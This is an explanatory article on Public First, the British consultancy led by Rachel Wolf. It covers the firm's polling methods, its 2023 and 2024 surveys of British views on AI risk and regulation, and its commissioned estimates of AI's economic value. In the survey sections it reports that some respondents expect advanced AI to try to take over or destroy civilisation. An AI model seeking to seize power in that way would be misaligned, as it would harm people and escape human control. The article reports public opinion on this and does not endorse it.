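# Rachel Wolf and Public First's polling on British attitudes to AI regulation

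## Rachel Wolf, Public First and how its polls are made

Public First is a British consultancy that runs opinion polls, models the economic effects of policies and products, and advises companies, charities and governments on policy. Rachel Wolf, a former adviser to Conservative politicians, co-founded it in 2016 and is its chief executive. In 2023 and 2024 the firm published two large surveys that asked UK adults how dangerous they think artificial intelligence is, who should control it, and how it will affect jobs.

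Wolf did not write those surveys. Dupont, Wride and Ali, who all worked for the firm, reported the results of the first in *What does the public think about AI?* (2023). Public First's findings are therefore separate from Wolf's own views, even though she leads the firm's policy work. Public First Action is a different organisation. It is the American group behind the $15 million campaign for AI safeguards described in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

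### Wolf's career

Wolf studied natural sciences at Cambridge and became a researcher in 2006 for Boris Johnson, then the Conservatives' higher education spokesman. According to Dickens, in *Profile*, a 2019 interview for the newspaper Schools Week, she took a job a year later advising Michael Gove, who was preparing the party's school reforms. Wolf then founded the New Schools Network, a charity that helped parents and teachers set up free schools, which are state-funded schools outside local authority control. Dickens dates the founding to 2010, but Wolf dated it to 2009 in an article for the website ConservativeHome when the charity closed in 2022. She also recalled that the charity designed the application system for new schools "down to writing the questions on the forms".

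In 2013 Wolf moved to New York to join Amplify, an education technology company owned by Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, where she ran one of the main product divisions. After that venture failed, she returned to London and advised David Cameron's Downing Street on education and innovation, leaving soon after Theresa May took over. She founded Public First in 2016 with James Frayne, a former communications director at the Department for Education. In 2019 she co-wrote the Conservative manifesto with Munira Mirza, the head of Boris Johnson's policy unit.

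Sources give Wolf different titles because they date from different years. Dickens called her "founding partner" in 2019, the 2022 ConservativeHome byline used "partner", and Public First's current staff page, *People*, lists her as "CEO". Stonehaven Global Holdings, a group of advisory firms, bought Public First in 2025. Bater (2025) announced in *Public First joins Stonehaven Group to bolster international economics and policy expansion* that Wolf would stay on as chief executive and join the group's board.

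### What the firm sells, and to whom

Public First's *How We Help Clients* divides the business into three parts. The policy and strategy staff help clients deal with regulation and the people who make it. The economists build models and write impact studies, which estimate what a company or a technology adds to an economy. The opinion researchers run polls and focus groups, and sometimes spend longer periods with people in their own towns, which the firm calls immersive research.

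Public First has a varied set of clients. *Insights*, its running list of publications, includes work for Save the Children, the BBC, the University of York, the Social Mobility Commission, Google, Meta and the trade body techUK. Some of its polling has no outside client listed, and some comes from an omnibus, a regular survey that puts unrelated sets of questions to one sample. The firm also polls for the news outlet POLITICO in Britain, the United States and other countries. Technology companies are important clients for its economics work, and Google, TikTok and DoorDash have all commissioned reports.

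Clients may hire Public First for research, persuasion or both. For Sizewell C, a nuclear power project, the firm modelled the economic case, recruited more than 250 businesses to back the scheme and ran a campaign for government approval. "We founded Public First to help clients make the best possible arguments," Bater quotes Wolf as saying when the firm changed hands. Wolf added that clients increasingly want help to campaign as well. This doesn't make the firm's polls wrong, but it gives readers reason to ask who commissioned each one and which questions the client chose to publicise.

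The March 2023 AI survey seems to do fairly well on that test. Dupont and colleagues mention no client and say Public First ran the poll to learn how the public was responding to AI. A firm that advises technology companies still has a commercial interest in being known for its knowledge of AI, but that interest is weaker than a client's stake in a particular answer. Seb Wride, who heads the firm's polling practice, and Jonathan Dupont, who heads its economics practice, are two of the survey's three authors, which shows how closely the firm's lines of work are connected.

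The founders have Conservative backgrounds, but the staff's politics are more mixed. Public First's *Team*, an older staff page, lists a former head of research for the Labour Party, a woman who ran Keir Starmer's private office while he was in opposition, and a former head of insight for the Liberal Democrats.

### The manifesto row of 2019

In October 2019 Johnson, by then prime minister, brought Wolf in to help write the manifesto for the coming election. The Independent called Wolf a "fracking lobbyist" in its headline. *Public First*, a critical profile by DeSmog, a website that tracks fossil fuel lobbying, reports that the firm's entries in the official lobbying register included Cuadrilla Resources, a shale gas company, and the Internet Association, a trade body for Google, Amazon, Uber and other technology firms. Critics saw a conflict of interest in someone with such clients drafting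 a programme for government.

That register covers only a narrow kind of lobbying. Consultant lobbyists must declare every quarter the clients for whom they have personally approached ministers or permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants), according to the public affairs agency PLMR. So the word "lobbyist" had a factual basis, though lobbying was only part of what the firm did.

Public First replied that Wolf's political work was separate from its commercial work. That answers a charge that clients were buying a place in the manifesto, and DeSmog identifies no passage that any client obtained. It is a weaker answer to the broader worry that someone who does both kinds of work can hardly forget what clients asked for when doing the political work. The same worry applies to any firm that sells both evidence and advocacy, and the polling industry addresses it through disclosure.

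### What the British Polling Council requires

A House of Lords committee found no formal regulation of political polling in Britain apart from a ban on publishing results while people are voting. Britain instead has the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies founded in 2004. Public First and Stonehaven are both members.

The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* obliges members to state, for every published poll:

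- the client who commissioned it
- the dates and the method of interviewing
- the population that the sample represents
- the sample size and the area it covers
- the percentages behind each conclusion

Within two working days, the pollster must also publish full tables or supply them on request. The tables must show the exact questions in the order they were asked, every answer option, and the figures before and after weighting. Public First does this in its *Polling tables* (2026).

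Under British Polling Council rules, private polls can stay private, but once a client releases one number from a poll, the rules apply to that number and the pollster must also release any other findings that cast doubt on it. In 2021, for example, a minister quoted a single finding from a survey that a member company had run for a government department. The council's president wrote to the department, which then released the related questions. The episode is recorded in the council's collected minutes, which include *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025*.

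Those minutes also show that the rule is unsettled, as several pollsters objected to it at the 2025 meeting. One argued that it could put clients off message testing, in which a pollster tests rival arguments on the public to see which works best. Another warned of clients "lying by omission". Public First sells message testing, so the outcome matters to its business.

The council's disclosure rules do not guarantee a poll's quality. The council says that membership implies no approval of a company's methods, and in 2024 it reminded members not to call themselves "accredited". Its remit does not cover focus groups. Not every member complies with the rules. PoliticsHome reported a complaint about three polls that JL Partners conducted for Reform UK, which appeared in the Times and the Telegraph with no mention of the party.

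### From panel to published table

For its March 2023 survey, Public First interviewed 2,003 UK adults online between 8 and 14 March, according to the survey's method note.

The work starts with a panel, which Pew Research Center (2023) defines as a group of people who have agreed to take surveys on an ongoing basis. Researchers build a probability-based panel by drawing at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, so they know each address's chance of selection. An opt-in panel takes volunteers. According to Talker Research's *Process + methodology*, companies usually find them through social media campaigns and affiliate websites and offer them an incentive for taking part. Good operators check who is joining. YouGov's *Global Reality Report* (2026), for instance, lists email validation, device fingerprinting and location checks for newcomers to its panel.

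Dupont and colleagues do not name the panel they used or say how its members joined. It was probably an opt-in panel, since pollsters who have paid for random recruitment tend to mention it. This omission is common enough that in 2025 Damian Lyons Lowe of the polling company Survation asked the council to consider disclosure of panel sources when it next redrafts its rules.

Small choices in the questionnaire can also change the results. Several of the 2023 questions asked respondents to tick every item they agreed with on a list. Dupont and colleagues warn that this format tends to understate agreement, because people do not always bother to tick every item that applies. A 30% result from a tick-list is therefore not equivalent to a 30% result from a yes-or-no question.

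Public First then weighted the raw answers, because the people who respond never match the country exactly. It used raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, to adjust the sample to national figures for region, social grade (a British classification by occupation), and "interlocked" age and gender. Interlocking means that it matched women aged 18 to 24, for example, as their own group instead of matching women and young people separately.

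Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people in a country where half the adults are under 50 and half live in the North. The sample has only 40 people under 50 and only 40 northerners. The pollster first multiplies the weight of each younger person by 1.25 and of each older person by 0.83, which brings both age groups to 50. The North now counts for only 37.5, so the pollster raises northerners' weights by a third and cuts southerners' by a fifth. This brings both regions to 50 but lowers the under-50s to 46.7. A second round of both adjustments brings the under-50s to 49.8, and after a few more rounds the sample meets both the age and region targets.

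| Group | People interviewed | Final weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, North | 10 | 1.83 | 18.3 |
| Under 50, South | 30 | 1.06 | 31.7 |
| 50 and over, North | 30 | 1.06 | 31.7 |
| 50 and over, South | 30 | 0.61 | 18.3 |

Each young northerner now counts three times as much as each older southerner. Every percentage in the published tables is the total weight of the respondents who gave that answer, divided by the total weight of all the respondents being counted.

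### The margin of error

A sample of 2,003 people will not give exactly the answer that the whole country would give. The standard measure of the gap that chance alone produces is the margin of error:

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the result contains the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. The margin is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for p = 0.5. For the March 2023 survey, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/2003), or about 2.2 percentage points either way. The margin is much larger for subgroups, reaching 6.9 points for 200 respondents, roughly the number a single region might supply.

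Weighting widens these ranges because it makes the result depend more heavily on some people's answers. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, calculates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the invented example, 100 interviews are worth about 90. If the weights in the 2023 survey varied by as much, its 2,003 interviews would be worth about 1,800, and the margin would rise only from 2.2 points to 2.3.

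The larger difficulty is that the formula applies to random samples, and an opt-in panel is not one. Nobody knows the chance that a given person would see an advertisement, join a panel and then answer this survey. Raking corrects only for the traits it uses and others correlated with them. A panel with too many people at ease with computers could match the country exactly on age, gender, region and social grade and still misrepresent attitudes to AI. AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, has taken up the problem in its disclosure standards. In its *Summary of changes for membership* (2026), it promises clear guidance on when measures of precision suit non-probability samples.

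Elections give some idea of the size of the problem. In 2015 the final polls on average put the Conservatives and Labour level on 34%, but the Conservatives won by 38% to 31%, according to the British Polling Council. An inquiry led by the social scientist Patrick Sturgis identified unrepresentative samples and the weighting applied to them as the main explanations, according to a case study for REF 2021, the national assessment of university research. The council now requires its members to attach a warning to voting polls that, based on past polls, a party's true support lies within 4 points of the estimate nine times in ten. For a random sample of 2,000, the formula would give a margin of only about 1.8 points.

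The 4-point figure does not carry over directly to a survey about AI, because voting polls have problems of their own, such as guessing who will turn out. But pollsters can measure a voting poll's error against the election result, and they will have no equivalent check on the share of Britons who want a new AI regulator.

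## What Britons told Public First about AI risk and regulation

In March 2023, 62% of UK adults told Public First that they wanted a new government agency to regulate AI models, far more than supported any other policy in the survey. Britain did not yet have an AI Safety Institute, and only 32% of adults said they had used ChatGPT. Public First repeated much of the survey in 2024 and added harder questions, including a choice between responsible development and staying at the technological frontier.

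### Support for a regulator in 2023

Murphy (2023) published the tables in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* at the end of March, along with tables for a survey of 2,053 Americans. The British questionnaire compared the proposed agency to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell.

Dupont and colleagues found majority support for the agency in every group they tested, whether they split the sample by age, gender, social class, education, ethnicity, Brexit vote, voting intention or ChatGPT use. That breadth makes the result more reliable. An online panel may well contain too many people who like technology, but both users and non-users of ChatGPT backed the agency, so a different mix of the two would still have produced a majority. But the wording probably raised support. The comparison with medicines gave people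 a familiar model, and the question, as Dupont and colleagues describe it, mentioned no drawbacks, such as slower access to new tools.

Respondents mostly wanted national governments, regulators and the courts to decide what people may use AI for. Only 21% said developers should decide, and 16% said the user should. Even people with otherwise libertarian views broadly agreed. Many respondents wanted very tight limits. While 81% said nobody should be allowed to use AI to help build a bomb, only 25% would let people ask it for arguments in support of communism.

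Only 20% of respondents thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea, while 42% wanted the government to fund more of it. Respondents also favoured some uses of AI that civil liberties groups tend to dislike. For example, 67% supported and 9% opposed a system that would spot threatening passengers on trains and alert staff or the police.

Some of these opinions were not deeply held. For example, 37% said AI companies should always need explicit permission to train on someone's text or images, but only 16% said the same of a person learning from them. When Public First asked people why their two answers differed, 78% chose the explanation that "humans and computers are different". Dupont and colleagues concluded that most had no clearly considered reason.

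### How many people feared a catastrophe

The 2023 survey measured fear of AI in several ways, with quite different results.

| What respondents said in March 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| They were worried about AI over the next fifty years | 49% |
| An important risk is that advanced AI tries to take over or destroy civilisation | 29% |
| There is a real risk that AI causes a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years | 20% |
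| There is at least a 10% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction within a hundred years | 21%, or 27% of those with an opinion |

Far more people were worried about other dangers, including a major international war (83%) and climate change (77%). AI came last when Public First asked which dangers on its list posed a real risk of a breakdown in civilisation. The 29% for a takeover came from a separate list of risks from advanced AI, where unemployment and military robots scored higher and misinformation scored the same. More people thought advanced AI would make us safer (32%) than less safe (18%).

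Dupont and colleagues give the extinction result as 21% in their summary and 27% in the main text. The 27% leaves out people who expressed no opinion, while the 21% appears to include them. The two figures are consistent if about 22% of the sample had no opinion, because 21 divided by 0.78 is 27. The 21% therefore better measures how many Britons saw a substantial risk.

The summary also puts the 21% next to a statement that "around half" of respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 in 100. In the main text, that half excludes people with no opinion, so it would be only about 39% of all respondents. Comparing the half with the 21% therefore overstates how far the sceptics outnumbered the worried.

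Most people who thought extinction highly unlikely did not doubt that advanced AI would arrive. Of this group, 12% said nobody would develop it within a hundred years, and 61% said other causes were more likely to destroy civilisation.

### The policies people supported in 2024

Public First produced its next British report in the summer of 2024 with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. According to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs*, the firm surveyed over 2,000 UK adults. It interviewed them before Rishi Sunak called that year's general election.

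ITIF describes its mission as promoting policies that accelerate innovation, so the firm's partner had a point of view. Even so, the report contains a good deal of support for regulation, and ITIF publicised some of it. Respondents could say that a policy should happen now, that they were open to it later, or that it was a bad idea. Dupont and colleagues list the ten policies with the most support for action now. Two of them would help workers who lose jobs to AI, and these are the other eight:

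| Policy | Should happen now |
|---|---|
| Require clear labels on AI-generated content | 76% |
| Make AI companies legally liable for harm from their technology | 70% |
| Require companies to disclose details such as training data and safety testing | 68% |
| Create an intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety and security | 68% |
| Ban exports of advanced AI technology to hostile governments | 65% |
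| Track data centres and advanced chips that could be used to develop advanced AI | 63% |
| Hold regular global conferences on the technology's progress | 61% |
| Ban AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% |

Labelling was the most popular measure, at a time when 72% of people were worried that someone would use AI-generated content to manipulate an election and 53% were not confident that they could spot such content online. Only 31% of adults felt able to explain how modern AI models work, so many of the 63% who supported tracking chips were probably endorsing the general idea of monitoring AI companies, with no firm view on that method.

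In the same survey, 56% agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. This seems to conflict with wanting mandatory labels now, but if the same sample answered both questions, at least 32% of respondents held both views, since 76% and 56% add up to 132%. The 56% figure is weak evidence that the public wanted less regulation, because the statement included a reason to agree with it, and few people want unintended consequences.

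Banning new AI research was the only policy that more people called a bad idea (40%) than wanted now (17%). Around half were open to a ban at some point.

Respondents had similar views on medical AI. They were almost evenly split on using AI to diagnose patients, with 38% in favour and 35% against. Support rose to 73% if a human doctor double-checked the result and to 65% if patients had a choice. About two-thirds opposed making it compulsory for patients.

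### AGI and superintelligence

Public First asked in both 2023 and 2024 when someone would first develop an AI "as smart as a human", the report's working definition of AGI. In 2023, 49% expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 47% in 2024. About a fifth in each survey said it already existed.

That last group may have had a modest standard in mind. In 2023, 46% said an AI would be as smart as a human if it could hold a conversation with one, which ChatGPT arguably could, and 49% said it would have to feel emotions. Only 16% thought an AI with human-level intelligence would be entitled to equal treatment, and only 25% would let it refuse a task.

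The questions about superintelligence were new in 2024, and people were much more hostile to the idea. Only 21% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, while 51% called it a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. About 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build one. Asked to suppose someone succeeded within thirty years, 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons and 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Only 27% expected economic growth to accelerate radically.

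When Public First asked how fast advanced AI should be developed, 10% wanted to speed it up, 35% preferred the current pace and 40% wanted to slow it down.

### Staying at the frontier or developing responsibly

Survey respondents can support labels, liability and disclosure without considering what the country might give up in return. Dupont and colleagues used a forced-choice question to find out whether people would still support regulation if it meant giving something up.

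Given two options, 39% of respondents preferred that the UK remain at the frontier by building new AI quickly, so that no other country had more powerful systems. Another 43% preferred that the UK develop AI responsibly, "even if this means slowing down" and countries such as China move ahead, while 18% did not know. The split cut across demographic groups and political parties.

The 4-point lead for responsible development is too small to rely on. The margin of error on a single percentage in a sample of this size is about 2 points, but the margin on a gap between two answers to the same question is larger, because a person who moves from one answer to the other changes both figures. The formula is:

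1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares as fractions, and n is the sample size. With shares of 0.43 and 0.39 and 2,000 respondents, the margin is 4.0 points. The true gap could plausibly be from zero to 8 points, and weighting widens that range a little. Rounding could also have turned a gap of just over 3 points into 4. The safest reading is that the public was close to evenly divided.

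Only 10% of adults wanted faster AI development when asked about its pace in general, yet 39% wanted the UK to develop AI rapidly when the alternative was falling behind. Even if everyone who wanted faster development and everyone who gave no preference about pace had chosen rapid development for the UK, they would make up only 25% of the sample. So if the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of adults were content with the current pace or wanted a slower one, but still wanted the UK to develop AI rapidly. They may have wanted the whole world to slow down without wanting Britain to slow down first. Separate approval questions cannot detect that kind of conditional support.

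The trade-off was not evenly worded. Public First stated a downside to responsible development but none to speed, though it could have added "even if this means taking more risks" to the frontier option. But "responsibly" is a flattering word, and hardly anybody wants to develop AI irresponsibly. The stated downside would lower support for responsible development and the flattering word would raise it, and nobody can tell from the result which effect was stronger.

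Naming China in the question probably made some people more likely to favour the frontier. It made the question about national security as well as the pace of development, and some respondents answered it that way. A 76-year-old woman wrote, "China is far too powerful as it is!", and several others mentioned security or subversive foreign powers. Dupont and colleagues do not report testing the effect by giving half the sample a version without China.

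A different question shows how much framing can matter. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a late 2025 poll in which 89% of UK adults agreed that companies should prove AI products safe before releasing them, "even if this slows things down". That wording mentions a delay but no foreign rival, and people could agree without rejecting another option.

Britons would also interpret the China option differently now. Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* reports that by 2026, 44% of Britons thought China led the world in AI and 26% thought the United States did. People who believe China is already ahead may see less to lose by slowing down, or more reason to catch up.

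### Which changes from 2023 to 2024 were real

The two surveys are safely comparable only where Public First asked the same question and offered the same answers. Even then, with two separate samples of about 2,000 people and shares near 50%, sampling error could plausibly explain a change of up to roughly 3 points.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | What the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing faster than expected | 38% | 54% | A real rise on the same question |
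| Human-level AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% | No clear change |
| Ban new AI research | 20% (good idea) | 17% (do it now) | Different answer options |
| Chance of extinction of about 10% or more | 21% (27% of those with an opinion) | 24% | Different wording |
| Support AI diagnosis | 45% | 38% | Probably a fall, if the wording matched |

The clearest change is that more people felt AI was moving faster than they had expected. Dupont and colleagues report that people were also about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions than in 2023, although curiosity remained the most common answer. That increase is relative. A one-fifth rise from the 17% who said they were scared in 2023, for example, would add only about 3 percentage points.

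The 2023 and 2024 polls asked about a research ban differently, so the figures do not show that support fell. In 2023 people judged whether a ban was a good idea. In 2024 they could say they were open to a ban later, and some who would have called it a good idea in 2023 may have chosen that answer instead.

The extinction figures are even less comparable. The 2023 question was about "advanced AI" and the 2024 question about "a superintelligence", which sounds more dangerous. The threshold also changed slightly, from at least 10% to more than 10%. Dupont and colleagues describe the 24% as a share of UK adults, so the natural comparison is with 21%, which suggests a small rise. Compared with 27%, it would be a small fall, but neither comparison is good evidence of a trend.

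In 2024, respondents judged several threats by the same threshold, so the results can be compared. Superintelligence scored about ten points higher than an asteroid strike and ten points lower than climate change.

### British opinion since 2024

The forced-choice result is now more than two years old. Public First's 2025 report in the same series covered Americans. Dupont and colleagues found them less enthusiastic about introducing specific AI policies straight away, more likely to call such policies bad ideas, and torn over whether slowing down would be worthwhile if it let China take the lead. Britons may have moved the same way, but we can't tell from an American sample.

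In June 2026, POLITICO reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain. Public First conducted the survey (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, places the UK among the five countries with the most negative views on whether AI would make society better or worse. Two years earlier, Britons had leaned towards optimism, with 39% expecting AI to make society better and 31% expecting the opposite.

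Reports on young Britons differ. Dahlkamp writes that their views mirrored those of Americans aged 18 to 24, who were optimistic about AI's effect on society by 4 points in 2025 but pessimistic by 13 points in 2026. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that net positivity among Britons of that age fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, which is still very positive. The two accounts must be based on different questions, and The Next Web's figures probably measure general feelings about AI.

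Both also come from small samples. If Public First divided its interviews evenly between countries, it spoke to about 1,200 Britons, of whom perhaps 120 were aged 18 to 24. A net score from a group that small can easily move by 10 points by chance.

Companies have paid Public First for other British polling on AI in 2026. Google commissioned surveys of 5,583 and 2,019 adults in March and April (Walkden, 2026, *New Polling for Google UK*). For *New polling for Tools for Humanity*, Public First asked 2,004 adults in January about AI, online fraud and ways of verifying identity online. Tools for Humanity develops technology to prove that an internet user is human, so it has a direct commercial interest in the answers.

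The best evidence of a trend comes from the ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, rather than from Public First. The ONS has repeatedly asked adults whether they agree that AI will benefit them. The share who disagreed rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. Over the whole period, the share who agreed slipped only from 38% to 36%, while the share with no view either way fell from 47% to 37%. Most of the new pessimists therefore seem to have been neutral before.

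## Jobs and the economy: the polls and the commissioned reports

Public First found in both of its British AI surveys that most Britons expect AI to raise unemployment, but far fewer expect to lose their own job to it. Over roughly the same period, its economists estimated in reports that Google and Microsoft paid for that AI could add hundreds of billions of pounds to Britain's annual output.

### Fear for the economy, confidence about one's own job

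In March 2023, 64% of adults expected AI to increase unemployment somewhat or significantly, and 20% expected no overall effect. People wanted governments to try to stop AI and robots from taking human jobs, by 57% to 29%. Among workers, 40% thought that within ten years an AI could do their job better than they could. Dupont and colleagues found that this share changed only moderately when they asked about the distant future, so many of the other workers probably thought their work could never be automated.

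In 2024, 66% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment. This does not show that the share had risen from 64% in 2023, because the gap is within sampling error and the measures were different. The 2023 figure combines people who expected a small increase with people who expected a large one, while the 2024 figure counts those who thought an increase was likely.

In 2024, 24% expected their own job to disappear entirely, 29% expected to oversee the AI, 29% to work fewer hours and 28% to take on other responsibilities. These shares add up to 110%, so some people evidently gave more than one answer. In 2023, 30% thought their job would disappear if an AI could do it better. Dupont and colleagues mention no such condition for 2024, so the fall from 30% to 24% may come from the wording.

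People can consistently fear for the economy and feel fairly safe themselves. If one worker in twenty lost their job to AI, unemployment would jump while 95% of workers kept theirs. Dupont and colleagues describe people as relatively optimistic about their own prospects, but 24% is a lot by this standard, because losing a quarter of jobs with nothing to replace them would cause mass unemployment.

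Familiarity may also explain some of the gap, because people know the awkward parts of their own work but judge other jobs by their titles. In 2024 respondents thought AI was most likely to take over computer programming, routine manufacturing and customer service, and most workers do none of these. Age matters too. When asked how likely it was that an AI could do their job as well as they could within twenty years, people aged 18 to 24 gave an average score of 5.22 out of 10, compared with 2.99 among those aged 65 and over.

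Only 5% of respondents picked higher wages from a list of possible benefits of AI, the lowest share for any option. Scientific progress and higher productivity were the most popular. The tick-list format may have lowered the 5%, but it applied to every option, so it does not explain why wages came last. Respondents seem to have thought that AI would make the economy more productive but that workers would receive little of the money.

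In 2024, 42% of workers were interested in formal training on how to use AI tools, and around half of those already using AI at work had taught themselves.

### What King's College London found in 2026

For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium interviewed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. Opinium found that 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, including 28% who were very worried. Asked to choose between two forecasts, 57% said AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment, and 17% said it would create at least as many as it eliminates.

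The 57% is lower than Public First's 66%, but it refers to a much worse outcome, so it does not show that people had become less worried. The question also had no option for a modest net loss of jobs, so anyone who expected one had to choose an answer that was too pessimistic, one that was too optimistic, or "don't know".

Workers were again less worried about themselves. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 55% of workers were not worried about AI replacing them and 38% were. Graduates were more worried (45%) than non-graduates (34%), which fits Public First's 2024 finding that people with degrees were slightly more likely to think AI could do their job. Among the public, 53% backed government-guaranteed retraining for displaced workers, and the same share backed funding it through a tax on companies that replace workers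 with AI.

### The estimates for Google and Microsoft

Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) estimated that AI could create over £400 billion in value for the British economy by 2030. Google released the report in July 2023, and Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) described it as the company's first on its British impact in three years. Microsoft commissioned a similar report from Public First, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which Bezalel (2024) announced on 15 May 2024.

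| | Google report, 2023 | Microsoft report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline estimate | Over £400bn by 2030 | Over £550bn by 2035 |
| Equivalent growth | 2.6% a year | An extra 2% a year |
| Tasks AI could help with | A language model rated how likely AI was to cut the time for each of 17,000 tasks by at least half | GPT-4 rated how likely AI was to cut the time significantly for over 17,000 combinations of task and occupation |
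| Speed of adoption | 10 to 20 years for the full effect | About 20 years from 2022, slow at first, then fast, then slow |
| Conversion into pounds | Weighted occupations by US employment and pay, then matched them to British ones | Weighted occupations by their share of British pay, then applied labour's share of national income |

The task lists come from O*NET, an American government database that breaks about 800 occupations into activities. In at least the Google report, Public First gave more weight to tasks that are more important or more frequent in each occupation. For Microsoft, it asked GPT-4 to reason through why AI might or might not help with a task before judging whether it would. Both methods therefore use a language model to assess what language models can do, although researchers outside the firm have used the same approach. The ratings are based on the technology of 2023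 and 2024, so they probably understate how many tasks AI can help with now.

The headline figures are for annual output, not cumulative totals over several years. Public First's *AI Works* (2025), a later report for Google, described the £400 billion as "annual economic growth by 2030". That would be about 16% of Britain's 2022 economy, which was roughly £2.5 trillion.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the £400 billion figure from the published method, which gives neither the average time saved nor the level of adoption in 2030. The report does estimate that new AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year. In a working year of 1,600 hours, 100 hours is 6.25%, and 6.25% of £2.5 trillion is about £156 billion. Time savings on that scale would account for less than half of the £400 billion.

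Public First attributes the Microsoft total of £550 billion to AI and cloud computing together in one passage and to AI alone in another. Its description of the model covers only generative AI.

### How adoption drives the total

The *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* from the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) sets out a British model that multiplies three numbers: how much AI improves a worker's productivity, the share of tasks it can help with, and the change in the share of firms using it. Public First's method has a similar logic. An invented example shows how much the change in the share of firms using AI matters.

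If AI can help with half of all paid work and cuts the time needed for that work by 40%, it frees 20% of paid time. If pay makes up 60% of a £2.5 trillion economy, wages total £1.5 trillion, so the freed time would be worth £300 billion a year once everyone uses AI.

Adoption takes time, and economists often describe it with an S-curve:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here A is the share of the full gain the economy has reached, t is the number of years since the start, m is the halfway point and k sets the steepness. The illustrative figures below start in 2022 and use a curve that runs from 1% to 99% over the period shown.

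| Time for full adoption | Adoption in 2030 | Gain in 2030 | Adoption in 2035 | Gain in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 94% | £282bn | 100% | £300bn |
| 20 years | 29% | £86bn | 80% | £240bn |
| 25 years | 16% | £48bn | 55% | £164bn |

AI is equally capable in every row, but the gain in 2030 is more than three times as large with 10-year adoption as with 20-year adoption, the two ends of the range in the Google report.

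In the example, moving from 20 years to 25 also cuts the 2035 gain by 32%. This is close to the result in the Microsoft report, where Public First found that an extra five years would reduce the £550 billion gain by over £150 billion, or at least 27%. But on the same curve, an economy that gains £550 billion in 2035 would gain only about £200 billion in 2030, half of what Public First had estimated for Google. The two reports may have used different curves or counted different benefits, so their estimates can't be assumed to belong to one forecast.

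Dupont and colleagues quote an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of a 1.5% boost to productivity in an advanced economy like the UK. They liken it to a Goldman Sachs forecast of extra growth each year over a decade in the United States. If the IMF figure is also annual, ten years of it would make a £2.5 trillion economy about £400 billion larger. Ten years at the Microsoft report's 2% would add about £550 billion. Public First's estimates would therefore be more optimistic than the IMF's but of the same order of magnitude. The Google report's estimate is the more optimistic of the two, because it reaches £400 billion in about seven years.

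### The 2025 and 2026 reports

*AI Works* came out in April 2025, with a foreword by Wolf. For its national estimate, Public First reused the £400 billion figure, adding that up to half of it depended on workers adopting AI. Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, dropped the "up to" and wrote "half".

The new evidence came from training pilots with school staff, trade union members and small businesses. Participants received a few hours of teaching, and three months later they estimated that AI was saving them 122 hours a year. Among women, daily use rose from 18% to 45%. These are large changes, but the pilots had no comparison group, and AI use at work was also rising nationally, from 28% to 34% in about six months. About 100 people in each group answered the final survey. In the small business group, 594 had answered the first, and those still using AI may have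 been more willing to reply again. Public First acknowledges that this was "not a formal academic study".

In June 2026 Google released Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026). It estimated that Google's products supported £140 billion of economic activity in 2025, up from £118 billion in 2023, and saved workers time worth £42 billion a year. The £140 billion covers all of Google's main products, including search advertising, so it is not an estimate of what AI adds.

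Writing for Google, Alessi (2026) emphasised a different result in *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity*, that workplace adoption of AI had risen from 34% to 73% in a year. The two figures are not comparable, because the 34% were workers who used generative AI at work, while the 73% used "AI tools" at work at least monthly. King's College London found in its April survey that only 46% of workers used AI at least a few times a month. BCG (2026) quotes the official business survey, in which 65% of firms did not use AI at all, although large firms use it more and employ more people. If adoption is nearer to 46% than 73%, the economic gains will arrive later.

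Public First also reported that the most advanced AI users were 84% more likely to have won a promotion in the past year, but the 84% is a difference in odds, the chance of promotion divided by the chance of no promotion. Among advanced users, 47% had been promoted, which gives odds of 0.89. Dividing by 1.84 gives odds of 0.48 for otherwise comparable workers, or a probability of about 33%. Advanced users were therefore roughly 45% more likely to be promoted. The firm adjusted for age, education, sector and several other traits but not for seniority, and it acknowledges that the link may not be causal.

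Meta, which has released open AI models, commissioned Public First's *Capability, control and growth*. The report estimated that faster and wider adoption of open-source AI could add £40 billion to British growth over a decade.

### Clients' interests and the firm's safeguards

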